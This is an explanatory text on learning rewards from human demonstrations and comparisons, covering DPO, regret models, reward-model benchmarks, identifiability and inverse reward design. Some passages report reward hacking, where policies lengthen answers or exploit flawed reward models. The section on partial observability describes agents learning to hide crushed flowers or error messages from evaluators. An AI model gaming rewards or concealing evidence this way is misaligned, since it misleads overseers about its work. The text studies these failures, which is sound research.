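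*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, compares reward models of different sizes by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, produced the highest style-corrected scores for open-ended answers on Arena-Hard. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. The larger reward model also improved accuracy on a mathematics competition by about 3% but made almost no difference to coding.

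### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs several large networks and has to generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective as RLHF. For one prompt, it is to maximize

Σ π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

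over all policies π, where the sum runs over possible answers y. The best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x)

Substituting this back into the objective gives λ log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence between π and π*. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* maximizes the objective.

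Z(x) is impractical to compute because it covers every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the term λ log Z(x) cancels. Let y⁺ be the preferred answer, y⁻ the other one and σ the logistic function. The loss for one comparison is then

L = −log σ( λ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − λ log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, and the update is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than standard RLHF and did at least as well at summarizing and answering single questions.

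DPO cannot score new attempts during training. Suppose the courier starts by choosing each route equally often, the owner compares only the path and the short route, and λ is 1. The two policies in the table then fit the owner's answers equally well, because each makes the path about 20 times as likely as the short route.

| Route | Starting policy | Best policy for the true reward | Another policy with the same DPO loss |
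|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 33.3% | 4.7% | 1% |
| Path | 33.3% | 93.6% | 20% |
| Detour | 33.3% | 1.7% | 79% |

The comparisons provide no information about the detour, and DPO training never samples it. A reward model that had learned the penalties for steps and beds would score the detour −8, so reinforcement learning would steer the policy away from it. A reward model can also be wrong about attempts it has not seen, but the loop gives people a chance to compare them. DPO can use new comparisons too, but someone has to collect them, whereas a reward model can score any number of new answers without more human work.

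The policy still contains an implicit reward, λ log(π/π₀), up to a constant for each prompt. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, used this reward to test DPO models alongside ordinary reward models. Computing it requires both the trained policy and the starting model. A separate reward model is easier to reuse for filtering training data, choosing the best of several answers or training another policy. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes beyond its training data compared with learning an explicit reward.

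### Do people add up rewards?

The formulas so far assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it. Suppose one clip shows the courier taking its first step along the path, and another shows it stepping back to the start. Both steps have a reward of −1, so the summed-reward model predicts no preference between the clips, but most people would prefer the step forward.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best decisions. They measure this with regret:

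regret(A) = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

As in potential-based shaping, V* and Q* are the highest expected returns from a state and after an action. An optimal action has zero regret, and any other action has positive regret. The probability of preferring A is

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( regret(A) − regret(B) ) )

In the courier example, the step forward has a regret of 0. The step back starts where the best return is −3, gets a reward of −1 and ends where the best return is −4, so its regret is −3 − (−1 − 4) = 2. The regret model predicts that the owner prefers the step forward 88% of the time.

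The two models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket that wins gives a high summed reward, but regret measures only the decision, which was bad. The models make identical predictions if both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and nothing is left to chance. This is true of the courier's complete routes, and of two complete answers to the same prompt if each answer ends the task. The distinction therefore matters more for robot clips than for single answers from a language model.

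To test the models on people, Knox's team recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After the team removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants remained.

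| Model of choice | Average loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| Always predicting 50% | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model did, though neither came close to predicting them all. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still depended on where the clips started and ended, as the regret model predicts.

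The team then learned rewards from the comparisons and computed the best policy for each. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, and the regret model's were usually slightly better. The team had collected part of the data specifically to improve the summed-reward model's results. Without those comparisons, that model's policies did worse than choosing moves at random.

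The study covers one small game, and participants had learned its exact payoffs before they made any comparisons. The regret model also depends on people recognizing good decisions, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task. Regret is also harder to compute, because V* and Q* depend on the reward that is still being learned. To avoid planning from scratch at every update, Knox and colleagues stored the feature expectations of a set of policies and estimated V* from whichever policy scored highest under the current reward.

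### Attention, strength of preference and rankings

Other models change how much each moment or answer counts. The Preference Transformer, which Yu and colleagues describe, gives every step of a clip a weight and replaces the sum of rewards with

Σ wₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ)

The weights come from an attention layer, a part of a neural network that learns which inputs matter most. If the owner mainly remembers the moment in a clip when the robot flattens a tulip, that moment can get a larger weight.

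People can also report how strongly they prefer an option. One way to use this information is a soft label. If "slightly better" corresponds to a label of 0.8 instead of 1, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 4, or about 1.4, and the model has no reason to push them further apart. Another method subtracts a margin m from the difference in scores:

L = −log σ( r̂(A) − r̂(B) − m )

A larger margin for "significantly better" pushes the two scores further apart. Both methods require a decision about what number each phrase stands for.

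Rankings of several options provide more information per question but take more effort. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, where the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. For the courier's routes under the true reward, the probability of the correct ranking is

P(path ≻ short ≻ detour) = e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁸) × e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁸) = 0.94 × 0.73 = 0.68

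With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. InstructGPT used the simpler alternative of splitting each ranking into pairs.

### Benchmarks for reward models

Testing a reward model by training a policy on it takes a lot of compute, so benchmarks instead check whether it gives the highest score to an answer already known to be better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Most have one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. Five categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer without strongly favoring one of the correct colors.

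The best model in the original tests averaged 84.1%, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on their size. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) converts reward models' scores on this benchmark into Plackett–Luce probabilities and checks whether, for example, choices given a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but ranking the models by calibration did not give exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

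### How well benchmark scores predict training results

Scores on RewardBench 2 are good predictors of how well reward models do in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to each question from seven tests. The correlation between benchmark score and average test score was 0.87. The correlation may be weaker in specialized fields. *PRMB* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.63 in counseling conversations, though that study judged the chosen replies by their similarity to a counselor's.

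Benchmark scores were much less informative about results in reinforcement learning. Malik's team used each of 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Low-scoring reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. These policies roughly matched a model trained with DPO on the same preference data, which scored 60.3. The best policy did better than the DPO model, although the team had tried many settings and reported the best checkpoint.

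Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped the policy. They had started from a different language model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik's team therefore recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model.

Other studies found that a higher score does not guarantee a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. In the Nvidia experiments, a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its benchmark score.

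A reward model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason, and accuracy doesn't measure this. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. When someone's presentation had gone badly, one such model correctly preferred a sympathetic reply, but its reason was that the reply used bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments can learn to add bullet points instead of expressing sympathy.

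The team used two generative reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The table shows how the reward models performed on pairs of answers from RewardBench 2 and what happened to the policy.

| Reward model | Correct choices | Share of correct choices with unsound reasons | Policy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | Kept improving |
| RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% | Reward rose, but test scores collapsed |

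Results from two models are not enough to prove that unsound reasons caused the collapse. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. But Lai and colleagues then tested a remedy by training generative reward models with a reward of 1 only when both the choice and the reasons were right. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of unsound reasons to 14.6%, compared with 29.0% when the reward depended only on the choice. Policies trained with the new reward models improved in science, coding, instruction following and general tasks.

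## What demonstrations and comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited demonstrations or comparisons can leave a learned reward wrong, because many rewards may fit the data equally well and because the method may assume a wrong model of how the person chooses. For instance, an owner who always takes the courier's path shows only that the penalty for a flower bed is above 2, and a thousand more trips would add nothing. If the owner takes the path out of habit, the trips may not show even that.

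### Rewards that fit the same data

A reward is identifiable if enough data could single it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward would leave each kind of data unchanged. They assumed unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

| Data | Changes the data cannot detect |
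|---|---|
| Behavior of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behavior of a Boltzmann-rational expert, β known | Potential-based shaping; moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs, β known | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length, β known | Rewards for impossible transitions |
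| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | At least those for noisy comparisons of complete runs, plus multiplying the reward by a positive number |

Adding a constant k to every reward is a form of shaping in endless discounted tasks, because a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state adds exactly k at each step. In theory, comparisons of segments can reveal the constant, but only if the segments differ in length, because it cancels out when they are equally long.

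Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change what an optimal expert does, but it changes how often a Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes. Noisy choices therefore contain information about the reward's scale that perfect choices lack. With β = 1, an owner who chooses the path over the short route 95% of the time reveals that the two returns differ by about 3, while an owner who never errs reveals only which is better. If β is unknown, the choices no longer determine the scale, because doubling β and halving the reward gives the same choice probabilities.

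### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the environment that produced them. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random.

Suppose a gate on the courier's path is closed half the time, and the trip takes 8 steps when it is closed. Setting out along the path then returns −6 on average. The short route returns −2 − c, where c is the penalty for crossing the bed, so the robot should cross the bed if c is below 4. An owner who ranks the path above the short route and the short route above the detour shows only that c is between 2 and 6. Asking the owner about gambles would determine c. If the owner is indifferent between the short route and a gamble with a 25% chance of the path and a 75% chance of the detour,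 both are worth −7 and c is 5.

Ambiguity also matters when the environment changes. On a breezy day, the wind pushes the robot into the flowers on 20% of its steps beside the flower bed. One reward gives −1 for each such step, whatever happens. Another gives 0 if the robot stays on the path and −5 if it lands in the bed. Both average −1, so a Boltzmann-rational expert behaves identically under either. In a gale that pushes the robot off 60% of the time, the averages become −1 and −3, so the two rewards can lead to different behaviour.

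Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. A reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average value in the new environment for every action whose transition probabilities change. The proof requires the reward to depend on the next state. Restricting the reward to the current state and action prevents this, but shaping terms can still mislead the agent, as they did the courier trained on advantages.

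Even in an unchanged environment, training may stop before it reaches the best policy. How the reward ranks the other policies then matters, and an optimal expert's behavior does not determine that ranking.

### Choosing tasks that reveal more

One remedy is to watch the same person in several tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) showed that a learner who can choose the tasks can use binary search to find, up to a constant, the reward of a human who acts optimally.

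Suppose the courier's designer knows only that the bed penalty is between 0 and 16. The designer closes the detour and varies the length of the path so that each demonstration halves this range. When the path is 10 steps long, the owner takes the short route, so the penalty is below 8. With 6 steps, the owner takes the path, so the penalty is above 4. With 8 steps, the owner takes the short route again, so the penalty is between 4 and 6.

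Amin and colleagues do this for every state at once by adding known rewards to each task. Finding every state's reward to within ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. If the learner cannot choose the tasks, it can still act for the person and receive a demonstration after each serious mistake. With d unknown reward weights, it makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, where ε is now the loss the person tolerates.

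### Choosing robustly among the rewards that fit

More demonstrations are not always available. Most methods then settle on one reward that fits and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set F of rewards that fit and choosing the decision x with the smallest worst-case loss:

x* = argminₓ max over r in F of L(r, x)

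Here L(r, x) is the loss from decision x if r is the true reward. The worst-case loss of x* also shows whether the data are good enough for the purpose.

Suppose the designer knows that the bed penalty c is between 2 and 10, and someone fences off the path. The short route's return minus the detour's is 6 − c, which lies between −4 and 4. The robust estimate of this difference is 0, with an error of at most 4, whereas an estimate based on an arbitrary penalty from the range could be off by 8. If the robot has to pick a route, tossing a coin limits its expected loss to 2, while always taking the same route could lose 4.

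Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return, m and M, that fit the feedback and outputs their midpoint, (M + m)/2, which is off by at most (M − m)/2. In a small simulated example with six pieces of feedback, the range ran from −0.62 to 1.02. Because that range includes zero, the feedback did not determine which policy was better. The estimate was 0.20, with an error of up to 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have given an error of 1.64.

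The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set. That depends on describing correctly how the person produced the feedback.

### Separating goals from irrationality

A learner could try to infer the person's way of choosing along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone cannot separate the two. They call any rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. The learner sees only the policy, and many combinations of planner and reward produce the same one. Here are four explanations of the courier's owner:

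| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| −1 per step, −5 per bed | Chooses the best route |
| 0 for everything | Follows the observed policy whatever the reward is |
| 1 for each action the owner actually takes, 0 for others | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |
| +1 per step, +5 per bed | Chooses the worst route |

A policy covers every situation, so all four explanations also agree about what the owner would do in other gardens, and choosing informative tasks no longer helps. Any reward fits the behavior if combined with a suitable planner. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward.

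The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue as follows:

1. Applying a planner to a reward takes one short instruction and gives the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Short instructions also turn the policy into the second and third explanations in the table, so these are about as simple as an explanation can be.
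3. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes one more short instruction. The owner who wants flowers crushed but always fails is about as simple as the careful owner.
4. A realistic account of a person has to include the details of human bias, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. It is therefore probably more complex than the degenerate explanations.

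The last step is a conjecture, supported by evidence of how much people's judgments of rationality vary. The other steps depend on a programming language in which the instructions assumed to be short really are short. The preference for simplicity still fails if it penalizes slow programs as well as long ones.

Adding assumptions helps. Boltzmann-rational choice with a positive β rules out both the owner who always picks the worst route and the reward of zero, which would make the owner choose at random. It still allows a reward for whatever the owner happens to do, so the designer needs a further assumption, such as that only steps and beds matter. A more flexible approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version promising.

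Other data can also help. In their example, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and judge from his confidence that he will win. Her action is the same either way, but someone who could see the steps of her reasoning, and knew what each step represented, could tell the difference. Ghosal and colleagues' method of asking for feedback on a known reward is easier to apply. It shows how a person chooses when given a goal, but it assumes that they choose the same way when pursuing their own goals.

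People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Their argument leaves open the possibility of learning goals from behavior, but it implies that the result depends on an assumption that cannot be tested against that behavior.

### What a wrong model of choice costs

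The owner who took the path nine times in ten shows how much an assumption can matter. With a step cost of 1, the estimated bed penalty is

c = 2 + ln 9 / β

so the earlier estimate of about 4.2, which assumed that β is 1, falls to about 3.1 if β is 2. With the unreliable gate, the first estimate sends the robot along the path and the second sends it through the flowers.

This seems to conflict with a theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022). Under the theorem, a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly in the same environment. But the theorem allows the whole reward to be rescaled, whereas the estimate above fixes the penalty for each step. Suppose the owner also takes the detour occasionally, once for every 55 trips along the path, and the robot learns both weights.

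| Assumed β | Bed penalty, step cost fixed at 1 | Step cost and bed penalty, both learned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 2 and 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1 and 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.5 and 2.1 | 4.2 |

When both weights are free, the error in β is harmless because it changes only their scale. If a designer fixes one weight at its true value, the error distorts the other weight, and the ratio between them is wrong even though the fixed value is correct.

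Other errors do more harm. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality when the person's choices follow some other pattern still finds the best policy, provided that the person's most frequent actions in every state are optimal, but it may rank the other policies wrongly. A learner that assumes the person is optimal has no protection against any error. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, none of the standard models guarantees that it will find even the best policy.

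### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Comparisons raise a further problem if people cannot see everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a person who sees an observation o, forms a belief B(τ|o) about which trajectory τ produced it, and compares expected returns:

P(o ≻ o′) = σ( β ( E[G | o] − E[G | o′] ) )

Here σ is the logistic function, G is the true return and the expectations use the person's beliefs. Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw the trajectory itself, so it learns how good each trajectory looks to the person instead of its true return.

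Suppose the courier can spend one extra step raking leaves over the tulips it has crushed. That trip takes 3 steps and has a true return of −8. The owner sees a quick delivery and some leaves, and believes with probability q that the leaves hide crushed flowers, so the trip looks worth −3 − 5q. If q is below 20%, it looks better than the path, and RLHF trains the robot to rake leaves. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the learned policy looks better than the truly best policy and the person overestimates it more.

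A suspicious owner causes a different problem. Suppose the owner cannot see the bed and, after an ordinary trip along the path, thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot crossed the bed. The owner estimates the trip's return at −6.5, although its true return is −4. If the robot spends 2 more steps showing the owner its clean wheels, the estimate rises to −6, so the robot learns to do this. This is overjustification, where the agent sacrifices true return to correct an underestimate.

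Lang and colleagues proved that if the state fully determines what the evaluator sees, and the best policies under RLHF differ from the best policies under the true objective, the policy that RLHF favors must show at least one of these faults. The same holds for DPO. In a simulation, an agent installed software while the evaluator saw only a log. The agent learned to hide error messages once the evaluator's trust in logs without them exceeded the level that the theory predicted.

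If the designer knows the person's beliefs, the reward model can take them into account. Some ambiguity may remain. For example, if the person sees only a heap of leaves, their feedback reveals only the average value of what might be under it. In three of four simulated settings where standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy, the corrected method found the best policy, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned returns. The simulations used a synthetic evaluator whose beliefs were known more exactly than anyone knows a real person's.

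### Measuring the distance between rewards

Researchers need a distance measure that ignores differences with no effect on behavior when they compare a learned reward with a known one. Subtracting one reward's values from the other's doesn't work, because multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but leaves every decision the same. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs also have similar values but lead to opposite behavior.

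Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts each reward into a canonical form that is the same for all shaped versions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The designer chooses distributions of states and actions, and the expectation is over independent draws of S, A and S′ from them. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the potentials cancel. The second step is the Pearson distance,

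D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores constants and positive scaling, so D runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

If the courier's choice of route is treated as a single decision, shaping only adds the same amount to every route's return. The Pearson distance between the routes' returns under two reward functions is then enough to compare those functions.

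| Reward | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| True reward, doubled | 0 |
| Bed penalty of 4.2 | 0.11 |
| Bed penalty of 3.1 | 0.26 |
| −1 per step | 0.54 |
| True reward with the sign reversed | 1 |

Penalties of 4.2 and 3.1 both rank the three routes correctly, but the distance also reflects errors in how much better one route is than another, and those errors matter when outcomes are random.

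EPIC puts an upper bound on how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other. In experiments, the distance also predicted how well policies trained on a learned reward would perform, even in unseen environments. Conveniently, computing EPIC requires the discount factor but not the transition probabilities. However, because it draws states and actions independently, it includes impossible transitions, such as the courier jumping across the garden, and a reward model may give meaningless scores to transitions unlike those in its training data.

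*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) addresses this with a distance called DARD, which uses the transition probabilities in the canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels, and most of the transitions are now realistic, although the last term can still pair two states that do not follow each other. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when only a few transitions have been sampled.

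Two rewards can also disagree seriously despite a small EPIC distance. For example, both might give the same enormous bonus for an impossible transition and opposite rewards for every other transition. They would be almost perfectly correlated, but the best policy for one would be the worst for the other. EPIC's bound would still hold, but it grows with the size of the reward, so here it would be too loose to be useful.

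*STARC* (2023) removes everything that cannot affect the ranking of policies in a given environment. Among all rewards that differ from R only by shaping or by moving reward between an action's outcomes, let c(R) be the one with the smallest length, that is, the smallest sum of squares. Dividing c(R) by its length gives s(R), and the distance is

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

If c(R) is zero, R ranks all policies equally and s(R) is also zero. The distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

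STARC has regret bounds in both directions. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the two rewards. If an agent switches from π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under R₂, its loss under R₁ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂) · (max J₁ − min J₁)

There are also two such policies for which the loss is at least L · d(R₁, R₂) · (max J₁ − min J₁). The positive constants U and L depend on the environment but not on the rewards. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance makes a large loss possible. Any other distance with both guarantees is equivalent to STARC up to constant factors. However, calculating a STARC distance requires the exact transition probabilities and discount factor, and a distance calculated for one garden may not hold in another.

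### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use this distance to study how large an error a slightly wrong model can cause. A wrong β still causes no error, as long as the reward can be rescaled. But even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce a distance of about 0.5, nearly the distance between "−1 per step" and the courier's true reward.

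Shaping explains the result for the discount factor. The true reward may contain a shaping term that cancels under the person's discount factor γ₁. Under a slightly different factor γ₂, the term leaves a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) at each step. With factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a potential Φ of 1,000, the remainder is 10, and it grows in proportion to the potential.

Small errors in the observed behavior can be worse. In any model where the policy changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality, an arbitrarily small error can produce a distance close to 1. This happens with rewards that barely favor one policy over another. If an owner takes the path on 51% of trips but the robot's sample shows 49%, the robot infers the opposite preference.

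These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and the courier's reward contains no huge hidden potential. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of these cases, provided the true reward is still a candidate. They also suggest combining demonstrations with other data.

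## Combining demonstrations, comparisons and written rewards

A demonstration, a comparison and a hand-written formula each leave different aspects of the reward undetermined, so a learner can rule out more rewards by using all three than by using only one. To combine them, it has to express them in a common form.

### Feedback as a choice

The model of choice that Jeon and colleagues use for demonstrations and comparisons also covers feedback whose options are not trajectories. A grounding function ψ maps each option c to the robot behavior it stands for, and the Boltzmann-rational formula then uses the return of that behavior, r(ψ(c)), instead of r(c).

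| Feedback | Options | Behavior each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | Staying put for the rest of the run, or carrying on as planned |
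| Written reward | Every reward function the designer could have written | What the robot does in the training environment under that reward |

The same method applies to less obvious signals. People tend to punish a robot for doing worse than they expected, so the method treats a punishment as a preference for the trajectory they expected. An untrodden carpet is also evidence of what people want, because they must have walked around it.

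Suppose the courier robot turns toward the flower bed and the owner switches it off before it moves. The robot considers bed penalties of 0, 3 and 6 equally likely. Standing there with the parcel for the rest of the run would return −5, while carrying on would return −2, −5 or −8, depending on the penalty. With β = 1, the owner would press the button with probability 5%, 50% or 95% respectively, so the press is evidence for a larger penalty.

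If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known, the robot multiplies their likelihoods:

P(r | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(r) · Πᵢ [ exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(c′))) ]

Each piece of feedback has its own options, grounding and rationality parameter. If the owner later says the path is better than the short route, the courier updates again.

| Bed penalty | At the start | After the owner switches it off | After the comparison as well |
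|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 28% |
| 6 | 33% | 64% | 72% |

Jeon and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 candidate rewards and assumed error-free feedback. A written reward that worked in two training scenes eliminated many candidates, but some of the remaining ones led the arm too close to the person or the table in two new scenes. One improved trajectory and one comparison eliminated all the candidates that led to bad behavior. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same model for demonstrations, corrections and halted runs.

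### Inverse reward design

The last row of the first table comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). A designer usually tests a reward in a few environments and adjusts it until the robot behaves well there. The finished reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wanted in those environments, but poor evidence about anything those environments did not contain.

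Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w the true weights. Let μ(w̃) be the feature expectations of a robot that optimizes w̃ in the training environment. The likelihood is

P(w̃ | w) = exp( β w · μ(w̃) ) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp( β w · μ(w̃′) )

The sum is over every reward the designer could have written. The designer is likely to write a reward if the behavior it produces in training earns a high return under the true reward.

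Suppose the designer wrote "−1 per step" for a garden without flower beds. The robot can't cross any beds there, so w · μ(w̃) is the same whatever the true bed penalty is. The same holds for every other reward the designer could have written, so the likelihood is equal for all three penalties and each keeps its prior probability of one third.

In a garden with beds, the same formula would support a different conclusion. Suppose the designer could have written either "−1 per step", which produces the short route, or a reward that produces the path. With β = 1, choosing "−1 per step" raises the probability that beds don't matter from 33% to 75%.

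Calculating Z(w) is the hard part, because each term requires working out the robot's behavior under a different reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of possible rewards instead of all of them. The other replaces Z(w) with the normalizing sum from maximum entropy IRL, raised to the power β. This amounts to running the robot on the written reward in the training environment, pretending that an expert gave β demonstrations, each with the resulting feature totals, and applying IRL to them.

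### Planning for the worst case

The robot now has a distribution over rewards and needs a way to act on it. It could maximize the average return, but that is the same as planning with the average reward and ignores how uncertain the robot is. Risk-averse planning instead chooses the trajectory with the best worst case:

τ* = argmax over τ of min over w of w · f(τ)

where f(τ) is the vector of feature totals and the minimum covers rewards sampled from the distribution. For a courier trained without beds and then moved to the original garden, the returns are:

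| Route | Penalty 0 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 6 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −2 | −5 | −8 | −5 | −8 |
| Path | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The robot takes the path under either rule, although the written reward favors the short route. If a fence blocked the path, the rules would differ. The short route is better than the detour by 3 points on average, but their worst cases are equal, so a risk-averse robot would have no reason to prefer the short route. A risk-averse robot also misses unexpected benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold.

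A subtler problem with worst-case planning is that rewards are only meaningful relative to a reference point, and the choice of reference point can change the plan. Measured against the path, the short route's advantage is 2 − c, where c is the bed penalty. This is −4 at worst, so the robot takes the path. Measured against the short route, the path's advantage is c − 2, which is −2 at worst, so the robot drives through the flowers. The designer therefore has to pick a reference point. In the team's tests, the average features from the training environment worked best. Choosing the worst reward separately for each step also worked better than choosing one for the whole trajectory, because no single sampled reward then had to be the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

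The main experiment used simulated grids with dirt, grass, a target and lava. The designer wrote a reward for a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then had to cross a map that was 5% lava. In the simpler tests the robot had a feature for lava, but any weight on it would have produced the same behavior in training. The robot therefore treated the weight as unknown and went around the lava, while a robot that optimized the reward as written could drive straight through it.

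The harder tests had no lava feature. Instead, the robot observed 50 numbers for each square that depended on the terrain, and the designer, who had forgotten that lava might exist, fitted a reward to examples of the other three terrains. Inverse reward design still helped the robot avoid lava. With or without inverse reward design, the robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into one of the three known terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

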